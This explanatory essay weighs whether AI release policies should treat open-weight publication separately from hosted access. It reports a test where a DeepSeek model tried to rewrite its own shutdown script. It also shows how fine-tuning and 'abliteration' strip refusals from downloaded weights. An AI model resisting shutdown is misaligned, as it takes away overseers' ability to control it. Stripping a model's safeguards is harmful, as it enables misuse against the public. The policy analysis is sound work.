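# Whether AI developers' release policies should govern irreversible weight sharing

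## Model weights, release routes and release policies

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does calculations with them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send questions in, or it can publish them for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. Publishing the weights is called an open-weight release. A release policy is a developer's written rules on which models it releases, by which route and under what conditions. People disagree about how much those rules should require before a developer publishes weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such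 as tougher testing, or get special exemptions, for instance from reporting rules.

Publication gets this attention because a developer cannot undo it, whereas a closed model's weights can still be published later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Meta recently moved from closed to open release with its Muse Spark model. In April 2026 it launched the model inside its own apps, with a private preview for selected partners (Fortune, 2026). In October it published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open, after extra safety training and a check against its internal risk thresholds, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen,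 2026).

### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

Running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights, which are numbers set during training. For example, a toy model might decide whether to answer a question using two inputs: whether the question is about chemistry (1 for yes, 0 for no) and whether it mentions a weapon (also 1 or 0). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers if the total is above zero. If training sets the chemistry weight to 1 and the weapon weight to −3, a plain chemistry question scores 1, so the model answers. A chemistry question that mentions a weapon scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the model refuses.

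Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change its behaviour. Say someone has a copy of the toy model and a few chemistry questions that mention weapons, each with the label "answer". The training rule is that whenever the model refuses one of these, both weights go up by 0.5. After the first example the weights are 1.5 and −2.5, and the total is −1. After the second they are 2 and −2, which gives 0, still a refusal. After the third they are 2.5 and −1.5, the total is 1, and the model answers. Three examples were enough to remove the refusal, and the model still handles ordinary chemistry questions as before. (Anyone with the file could also have typed 0 over the −3.)

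In a real model no single number holds a refusal, but fine-tuning works in the same way, by nudging weights towards the examples. Real models are also far larger. Inkling, an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines, has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active at a time, according to IBM. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardware needed for a smaller model, Meta's older Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it fills 405 gigabytes of memory, so running it takes at least eight data-centre chips and costs $200,000 or more upfront, before servers. Fully fine-tuning it takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, although cheaper methods exist and users can rent the hardware. A model with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer.

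At least for the largest models, not everyone who can download the weights can afford to use them. But the barrier is lower than the price suggests. Tse and colleagues point out that one well-equipped team can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered copy, so that others don't have to do that work.

### Open-weight and open-source release

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. In software, the term implies that anyone can see, change and redistribute everything needed to build the program. For an AI model, that would include the training code and a good description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard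 definition of open source. Some developers do release fully open models. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

Licences also differ. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, mostly uses the permissive MIT licence. Muse Spark Open has much tighter terms. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), products must display "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and every user must accept a list of prohibited uses. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) are also doubtful about enforcement, citing the alleged use of Meta's earlier models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

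The weights matter most for risk, because someone who has them can change how the model behaves without the data and code needed to rebuild it from scratch.

### The range of release routes

Between keeping a model secret and publishing it there are several intermediate routes. The table orders them by how much the developer gives up.

| Route | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
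| Internal use | Nothing; only staff run the model | Full control |
| Hosted access | Send requests through a website, app or programming interface | The weights, a view of how people use the model, and the power to filter, slow or block any user |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a custom version on the provider's servers | The same powers, although custom training can weaken the model's refusals |
| Weights for vetted parties | Approved recipients run and alter their own copy | A choice of who gets a copy, and much less control over what they do with it |
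| Public download | Anyone can run, alter and pass on the model | A licence, and whatever the developer trained into the weights beforehand |

Hosted access covers any use of a model that stays on the provider's servers, from a free chatbot to a paid programming interface (API) that other companies build products on.

Developers often combine routes. Thinking Machines put Inkling's full weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models, and offers hosted fine-tuning of the same model through its Tinker service. It also previewed a smaller related model but was withholding the weights until it finished testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Z.AI first let security partners try GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened hosted access, and released the weights once safety evaluations were complete. DeepSeek's policy, published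 on 3 December 2026, requires separate approvals for hosted service and open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model can be approved for only one of them.

### Safeguards that stay behind and safeguards that travel

The same model can pass on one route and fail on another because the safeguards around it can differ. A company hosting the toy model could add a filter, a separate program that discards any message containing the word "weapon" before it reaches the model. Somebody who downloads the model gets the weights, 1 and −3, without the filter.

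The filter is a service-level safeguard, a category that includes filters on questions and answers, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. The host runs these safeguards, so they do not come with downloaded weights. The −3 is an in-model safeguard, a safety property that training has put into the weights. It comes with the download, but whoever holds the weights may be able to remove it, as the three fine-tuning examples did. Some in-model safeguards are harder to undo than others. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the model has no hidden ability for an outsider to restore, though the outsider can still supply the missing material later.

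DeepSeek distinguishes the safety it builds into a model through data filtering and training from the external guardrails it adds at the service level, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Because the guardrails do not ship with the weights, DeepSeek assesses open-weight release separately from its service and runs tests without the guardrails on every model it plans to open, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

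A provider's guardrails can make a large difference to a model's behavior. In November 2026, Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned of one of its models. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

A hosted model's safety rating is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is as a download. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the model's remaining risk as "moderate or lower", but that rating applies to a chat interface within Meta AI, with mitigations in place. Meta could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for the model without safeguards. For Muse Spark Open, Meta tried to compensate for some of the lost safeguards with additional safety training, meant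 to help the model resist misuse without external guardrails. Meta still recommends that anyone who deploys the model add their own guardrails.

### What open weights are good for

One argument for publishing weights is that it helps research. Some work on how models function internally needs the weights, which an API does not expose. Hosted models can change without notice, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on it. Outsiders can also check the developer's claims. Bengio and colleagues agree that someone is more likely to find a flaw when more people examine a model, but add that this is not guaranteed.

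The practical attractions of open weights are privacy and local control. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Meta promotes Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, for its privacy, since an assistant that drafts someone's replies and organises their files needs extensive access to their personal information. Local models also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a model on a phone to diagnose cassava disease from a photograph of a leaf. Security teams can adapt a model to their own systems and keep using it whatever the supplier decides.

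Competition is another argument for releasing weights. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' API use, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so this is partly a sales argument. But there is real demand for such models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights.

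Some of these benefits do not depend on publishing the most powerful models. The cassava app needs only a small model, so a rule limited to the most powerful ones would not affect it. But safety research on frontier systems and competition with the market leaders do depend on powerful models, and withholding those weights would hinder both.

### Who publishes weights in December 2026

The strongest models are closed. In the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis that Mozilla used on 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading models only through hosted access. OpenAI has also published the weights of its gpt-oss models, which Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) introduced, but these were separate from its flagship line.

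The leading publishers of open-weight models are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM). Lambert estimates that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be ahead of the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Reflection's first model, Beam. Thinking Machines is the other notable American entrant. Özcan and colleagues note that the French company Mistral is known for its open-weight models. Meta releases the weights of some models but keeps its stronger Muse Wonder models closed.

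The companies' public positions on open weights mostly match their products. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, though its new policy sorts models into tiers and places extra conditions on the higher ones.

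### What a release policy contains

Developers usually include their release rules in a broader safety policy. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They vary a good deal, but a typical one names the risk areas the developer worries about. For each area, it sets a threshold, a level of ability at which stricter rules apply, and describes the tests that show whether a model has reached it. It then lists the safeguards required above the threshold and explains how the company decides whether to go ahead. Eleven of the twelve also have rules on securing weights, but those rules are meant to prevent theft and were not written to cover a company publishing its weights on purpose.

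OpenAI's Astra model is an example of how a release policy works. For the risk of cyberattack, OpenAI's policy sets a threshold called Critical, which describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach this threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out the stronger safeguards that release then required.

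*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek tests, in order, what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available on the chosen release route reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Only the third test depends on the route, and it is the one that a release of downloadable weights is most likely to fail.

DeepSeek applies these questions to four risk areas, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists:

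- **Cyberattack:** the model helps people break into computer systems, or does it for them.
- **Chemical and biological harm:** the model helps someone design, make or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation:** people use the model to change beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deceit.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model.

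Other developers share only part of this list. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and at least ten cover cyberattacks, but only two, Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, cover manipulation. Six cover AI that automates AI research. DeepSeek puts this risk under loss of control, along with self-copying and deception. METR listed only cyber, chemical and biological risks for Meta, but Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has since added loss of control.

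Whether a policy on weights should cover loss of control is disputed. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. DeepSeek does test for it, with the guardrails off. Concordia's shutdown test gives some support to DeepSeek's approach, since the provider's guardrails cut the rate of attempts to avoid shutdown by more than two thirds, and a downloaded copy would run without them. But this result covers only one behaviour in one model, and an attempt in a test does not show that a model could stop people from switching it off.

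## What can be undone after weights are published

A developer can delete a model's download page, but it can't delete the copies people have already made. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI brought back the previous version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

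A developer loses most of its control over a model's weights when someone first downloads them. It can still do a few things afterwards, some of which work on some people.

### From the upload to other companies' products

Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a small image generator with 4 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence on 22 July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that a developer loses all of a host's powers over any downloaded copy, including the ability to monitor use, limit request rates, ban accounts, update safeguards and retire the model. A developer that also runs a hosted version keeps these powers over that service, but a customer it bans can still download the weights.

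Once weights are published, users choose whether to install a fix. The developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Tse and colleagues point out that the provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can roll out a fix to everyone at once.

Withdrawing published weights works only until somebody else uploads a copy. Microsoft removed Mage-Flow from Hugging Face, apparently around the end of July. *Mage-Flow*, a page by M-vdBerg on the same site, now offers an archived copy, with checksums (short codes that change if a file changes) so that others can verify the download. The page gives no reason for Microsoft's decision. According to the page, the MIT licence allows the re-upload, and the model needs about 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card has.

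Other people repackage a model so that it runs in more places. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* provides the files in the format used by ComfyUI, a program for running image generators. One of them is a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely. Four billion weights take up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 4 gigabytes at one byte.

Few good figures exist on how quickly published weights spread. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), which covers the four weeks to 14 July, has some. Tencent released Hy3, a model with 299 billion weights, on 2 July, and official compressed versions followed within eleven days. Compressed copies of two other models, Ornith and Qwythos, had 1.79 million and 2.04 million downloads in thirty days, not counting downloads from the models' main pages. These download counts overstate how many people have a copy, because automated systems fetch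 the same files repeatedly. They also leave out downloads of M-vdBerg's mirror, for which Hugging Face shows no count, and copies passed from one hard drive to another, which nobody counts.

People also alter published models. Some add a language or a specialist skill. Others remove the refusals, often by "abliteration", which means finding and disabling the small part of the model's internal machinery that determines whether it refuses. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. The developer's safety tests covered only the original, and nobody has to repeat them on the altered copy. Someone else can then alter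 that copy again, and after a few rounds it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

Companies also build open-weight models into their products. A company that hosts such a model has some of the control the original developer gave up, because it can monitor its own customers, limit their requests and ban them. It cannot control other copies, and its users may not know which model they are using. Any flaw in the original model also affects every product that relies on it, and each company decides whether to install a fix.

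### Models that developers tried to withdraw

The best-known early case was the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to selected researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files as a torrent, which users download directly from one another rather than from a central server.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet.

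The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the case with the clearest harm. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its host eventually took it down, but it "still circulates widely", according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, which gives no figure. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making this kind of material.

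Microsoft again tried to withdraw a published model in 2025. On 25 August it released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with four different speakers. Eleven days later, on 5 September, it removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It also took down the weights of the largest version, but users had already copied them. They are still available from *vibevoice-models*, a Hugging Face collection that got them from another user's backup.

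Microsoft acted within hours in one case and within eleven days in another, and it was too late both times. These cases may make withdrawal look somewhat less effective than it is, since a successful withdrawal leaves no mirror to write about. An obscure model that nobody copied could well disappear for good. But release policies are mostly about powerful models, which many people will want to copy. None of these accounts measures how far use fell after the official version was withdrawn, though it may have fallen quite a bit among people who only wanted to try the model.

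### What still works, and on whom

Licence terms can deter organisations that have something to lose, such as companies with lawyers and customers, as long as the developer seems willing to enforce them. They are unlikely to deter criminals. People who upload altered versions also don't reliably pass on the original restrictions, as Tse and colleagues note. A developer that chooses a permissive licence gives up most of this control from the start. For example, Microsoft's MIT licence lets others redistribute Mage-Flow. M-vdBerg offers to take down a mirror of it if a rights holder asks, but the licence doesn't require this.

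Hosting platforms can do more, because most people look for models in only a few places. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader was still offering another GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed, which turned down only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Similar models from other people were also still up. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for breaking into computer systems, but someone who strips out refusals can say they had no such purpose. The company didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

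Taking down copies of a model with its refusals stripped out still helps somewhat. Skilled criminals can strip the refusals on their own, but many other people would only use a ready-made version. A takedown stops them until they find another copy, which may not take long. Torrents make copies easier to find. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, the home page of an index of open models, promises downloads "that can never be taken down". That is a marketing claim, and a torrent stops working if everyone stops sharing it. But while people are sharing it, a developer has no single company to complain to.

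An improved successor draws away users who want better performance or support, but not those who prefer the old model because of what it lets them do. Microsoft released a new speech generator, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December 2025, three months after it withdrew the earlier one, and the *vibevoice-models* collection offers both models.

Warnings to defenders make a published model less useful to attackers, without trying to stop anyone from having it. If a software company repairs a security hole before someone uses an AI model to find it, that hole stays closed in every system that installs the repair, whoever has the weights.

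Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did not publish its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) until 8 July. For those three weeks, attackers could use the model while defenders had no official account of what it could do. The assessment found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities close to those of a closed model from February 2026. Z.AI gave advance warning about the next version, GLM-5.3, announcing on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the delay was because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

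Two weeks is not long enough to repair much software. Anthropic gave defenders more time by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted partners in spring 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived. Anthropic published that analysis and competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in making closed release look good. Finding a vulnerability is also only the first step towards repairing it. Still, defenders had months of warning because Anthropic had kept the weights, and a developer can't provide that warning once it has published its own. Some risks also have no comparable repair, since no patch can keep the public from being fooled by fake voices.

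**Tracing** helps people find out where an altered copy of a model came from. A developer can hide a mark in the weights, and researchers can compare two models statistically to see whether they were trained independently. Casper and colleagues think this could help with studying how models spread and enforcing licences. Tracing doesn't prevent anybody from running a model, though, and some marks work by adjusting how the model picks its words, which users can switch off.

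A developer might keep the ability to switch off a published model by locking it to particular secure chips, or by publishing it in encrypted form so that users have to send every input to the developer for encryption before the model can process it. Casper and colleagues doubt that either method is practical for now. Locking requires specialised hardware, and current encryption methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, at least ten thousand times fewer than Inkling has. Since users couldn't run such a model independently, these would also not be open-weight releases in the usual sense.

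### The hardware barrier and control of cloud computing

The cost of running the largest models is probably the most effective barrier left after publication. It doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, but it falls over time.

The memory a model needs in gigabytes is roughly its number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Inkling's 975 billion weights take up 1,950 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 975 at 8 bits and about 490 at 4 bits. All of them normally have to be in memory, including those inactive at any one time, so even the 4-bit version is far too big for a personal computer.

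Developers now compress weights to well below 4 bits each. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* describes Bonsai, a model with 27 billion weights that uses 1.125 bits for each, which shrinks it from 54 gigabytes to less than 4 while keeping about 90% of the 16-bit version's performance. If the same method worked as well on Inkling, which is very uncertain, the weights would take up about 137 gigabytes and fit on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. The lost 10% might also matter more for a difficult cyberattack than for an ordinary chat.

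The barrier stops hobbyists and small criminal groups until someone compresses the model far enough or a smaller model can do the same job. It does not stop governments or rich criminal organisations. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. That is some comfort, but these actors could also do the most damage.

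People who can't buy the hardware can rent it, which gives cloud companies some control. These companies can check who their customers are and close the accounts of anyone who misuses a model. This stops people who need rented machines and can't find a less careful provider. It works better against someone running a large public service than against someone renting a few machines for a weekend, because a company renting out bare machines doesn't necessarily know which model is running on them or what it is doing. Customers may not need to rent machines at all if another company already sells access to an altered version of the model.

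### Are hosted models irreversible too?

One counterargument is that hosted models can't really be taken back either, because somebody might steal the weights and competitors can use a model's outputs to train imitators. If that's right, hosting a model gives developers much less control than it seems to.

A developer can still withdraw a model that it hosts. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer worldwide. This was crude and cut off many customers who had done nothing wrong, but Meta could not do the same with Muse Spark Open.

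A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose control of them through theft. A stolen copy is as far out of its reach as a published one, and if the thief posts it online, the result is an open-weight release that the developer hasn't prepared for. But if a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that someone will steal a model's weights during the year when they matter most, it has a nine in ten chance of still being able to recall the model, compared with no chance if it publishes. Some thieves also have good reason to keep their copy to themselves. A government that stole a model for its hacking abilities would hardly want its rivals to have them too. The possibility of theft is a much stronger objection when a developer has poor security, and such a developer shouldn't assume that it can take a model back merely because it never published the weights.

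Imitation is harder to assess. Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs, and American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing it without permission. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

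Even if Lebovic is right, imitating a model takes more than copying its weights. The imitator has to collect the model's outputs, pay for the training and wait for the result, and the original provider can close the accounts collecting the outputs. Imitation does limit how long a recall is useful, because turning off the original achieves much less once a rival has published a model that is about as good. How long that takes also matters for estimating what withholding weights would achieve.

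A recall by any route also can't undo what people have already done with a model. If someone has used it to write a working attack program, they still have the program after the provider closes their account.

### How reversible each route is

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the public release of weights. But sharing weights with vetted parties should be a separate category between hosted access and public download, because the developer knows who has the copies and can ask them to delete them. The LLaMA leak is a reason not to rely on this.

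| Route | How reversible | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Almost fully | Stop using the model and delete it | Theft of the weights |
| Hosted access | Mostly | Patch the model, ban a user or turn it off for everyone | Theft, imitation, and whatever users have already done with the outputs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Mostly | The same, including for custom versions on its servers | The same |
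| Weights for vetted parties | Partly, while every recipient cooperates | Stop supplying updates and ask recipients to delete their copies | Any copy that a recipient keeps or leaks |
| Public download | Hardly at all once others have copies | Remove the official page, publish a better version, enforce the licence and warn defenders | Copies, altered versions and other companies' products |

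## Deciding whether the policy should cover weight sharing

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a developer can't take published weights back. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, acknowledges that a developer loses control of them on release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. People disagree about how a release policy should address this. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Thinking Machines think publishing weights needs its own decision, with stricter conditions than hosted access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants open and closed models to face the same mandatory tests. Many other companies and writers treat openness as the default, and some don't trust AI developers to decide who gets a powerful model.

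### The dispute over Kimi K3

The letter came out of an argument about one Chinese model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). No Chinese model had done that before. Kimi K3 also cost far less to use than competing American models.

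Moonshot uploaded the weights later, on 27 July, one day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. So most of the dispute happened while K3 was only a hosted model, and Moonshot could still have decided against releasing the weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Others had been expecting a crackdown, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the speculation back to January 2025, when DeepSeek released its first widely noticed reasoning model.

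The Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against foreign developers that "steal" from American companies through distillation. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Mike Masnick (2026) doubted that distillation explained K3, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time, so Moonshot would have had little opportunity to copy it.

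Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted the letter on 24 July with 25 signatories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had declined to sign. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organisations.

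Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia gains from each new model because all models need chips, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that companies that sell hosted access gain when governments scrutinize their open competitors more closely.

The letter is also weaker evidence about release policies than its list of signatories suggests. They were asking the US government not to restrict open models, and a company can oppose a legal ban while keeping its own weights private, as OpenAI and Google do with their leading models. Meta also signed, but it still checked Muse Spark Open for risk before publishing it.

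### A separate decision for weights

DeepSeek supports open weights and still has the most explicit separate rule for them. Under its policy, as ChinaTechNews describes it, the company decides which release route suits each model and on what conditions, rather than choosing to be an open or a closed company. It does this partly because a developer loses control of weights after publishing them. According to 刘, DeepSeek also holds that risk depends not only on a model's abilities but also on how it tends to behave, which resources it can use and where it runs. If that's right, one approval can't cover both open and closed release.

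Concordia AI and Z.AI reached a similar view for the same reason, and Tse and colleagues wrote an entire risk framework for open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* favours openness because every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and open weights let others inspect and revise them. But the company also thinks nobody knows whether a model with very strong hacking skills would help defenders or attackers more, and that releasing weights indiscriminately is therefore unsafe. Its rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports and reassess later, since a model that is too risky to publish today may be safe to publish once defences have improved. The company does not promise that every model will eventually be safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues likewise argue for tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety.

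This rule is weak because almost any decision can satisfy it. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step, or how much uncertainty should count against taking one. Its first decision was fairly easy. Models at least as strong as Inkling in the dangerous areas were already available to download, so publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add much risk. The decision would be harder for a model clearly ahead of every open one, and a policy needs to give more guidance for that case than an appeal to "the evidence".

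### The same tests for open and closed models

Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anybody much safer, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to launch a cyberattack or biological attack.

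Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment here means whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks open models may well carry more risk, since their developers can't monitor or withdraw them, but he wants to use tests to find out whether they do. He also allows that new training methods might make open models safer. The testing would have to be global to work. He thinks even the Chinese government might cooperate on biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

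This sounds like the opposite of a separate rule, but the difference depends on what exactly the developer tests. Imagine a model that would give real help with a biological weapon if someone removed its refusals, but that reliably refuses behind a host's filters. There are a few ways to give it "the same test":

- **Test the bare model, without its refusals.** It fails, and the developer can't release it by any route, although the hosted version might have been safe enough.
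- **Test the hosted service.** It passes, and the developer publishes weights that anyone can turn into the dangerous version.
- **Test whatever outsiders will be able to use on each route.** The hosted service passes and the weights fail.

Only the last of these makes sense, and in practice it means deciding separately whether to share weights. The problem already exists, since Meta's risk rating for Muse Spark held only with safeguards in place.

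Amodei still differs from the first group because he would hold both routes to the same standard, while the first group demands more confidence before a step that a developer can't reverse. Anthropic also has less to lose from his proposal than some of its rivals, since it doesn't publish weights and so would have no open release that could fail the test.

### Openness as the default

The letter's signatories make the usual case about cost and competition, and also argue that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make it safe. Thieves can steal a closed model, customers can misuse it, and it can go wrong in ways that outsiders can't see. If a few such models run everything important, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", without a presumption that closed systems are safer.

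The letter does not define "demonstrated", though much depends on what it means. If a developer has to wait until a published model has hurt somebody, it will learn about the danger too late to withdraw the model. If a harmful result in a laboratory test is enough, the signatories are much closer to Amodei than the summer's headlines implied.

Masnick makes a more strategic argument. Linux, the free operating system, came to run most of the internet, and Masnick expects an open-weight model to play a similar part in the next generation of software. If American companies withhold their weights or the government restricts them, Masnick argues, developers elsewhere will build on Kimi or Qwen. Whether withholding weights achieves anything when others publish theirs is a separate question. Masnick is also unsympathetic when companies that trained their models on other people's books complain about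 distillation.

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, goes further than anyone else here. *An open letter to Dario* (2026) calls for a law that would make companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, on the day they release it. Gold argues that every other kind of regulation ends up protecting the companies it is meant to restrain, because only the leading developers understand the technology well enough to help write the rules. Gold adds that each incident leads to another rule, and only large companies can afford the lawyers.

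I don't think Gold's remedy works, even for someone who shares the diagnosis.

The proposal makes no exception for dangerous models, so OpenAI would have had to publish the weights of Astra, a model OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattack. The proposal also doesn't cover internal models, and it lets governments use unreleased ones. A company that didn't want to publish its best model could therefore restrict it to itself and the government, which would concentrate access more than any other outcome.

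The distrust behind the proposal is harder to dismiss, because a company that earns its money from hosted access has a reason to conclude that open release is too dangerous, and outsiders can't easily tell when that conclusion is honest. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes a milder remedy. Leading developers would get the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security, in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would keep a safety check on weights but take some of the discretion away from the developer.

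### Why an irreversible step needs a higher bar

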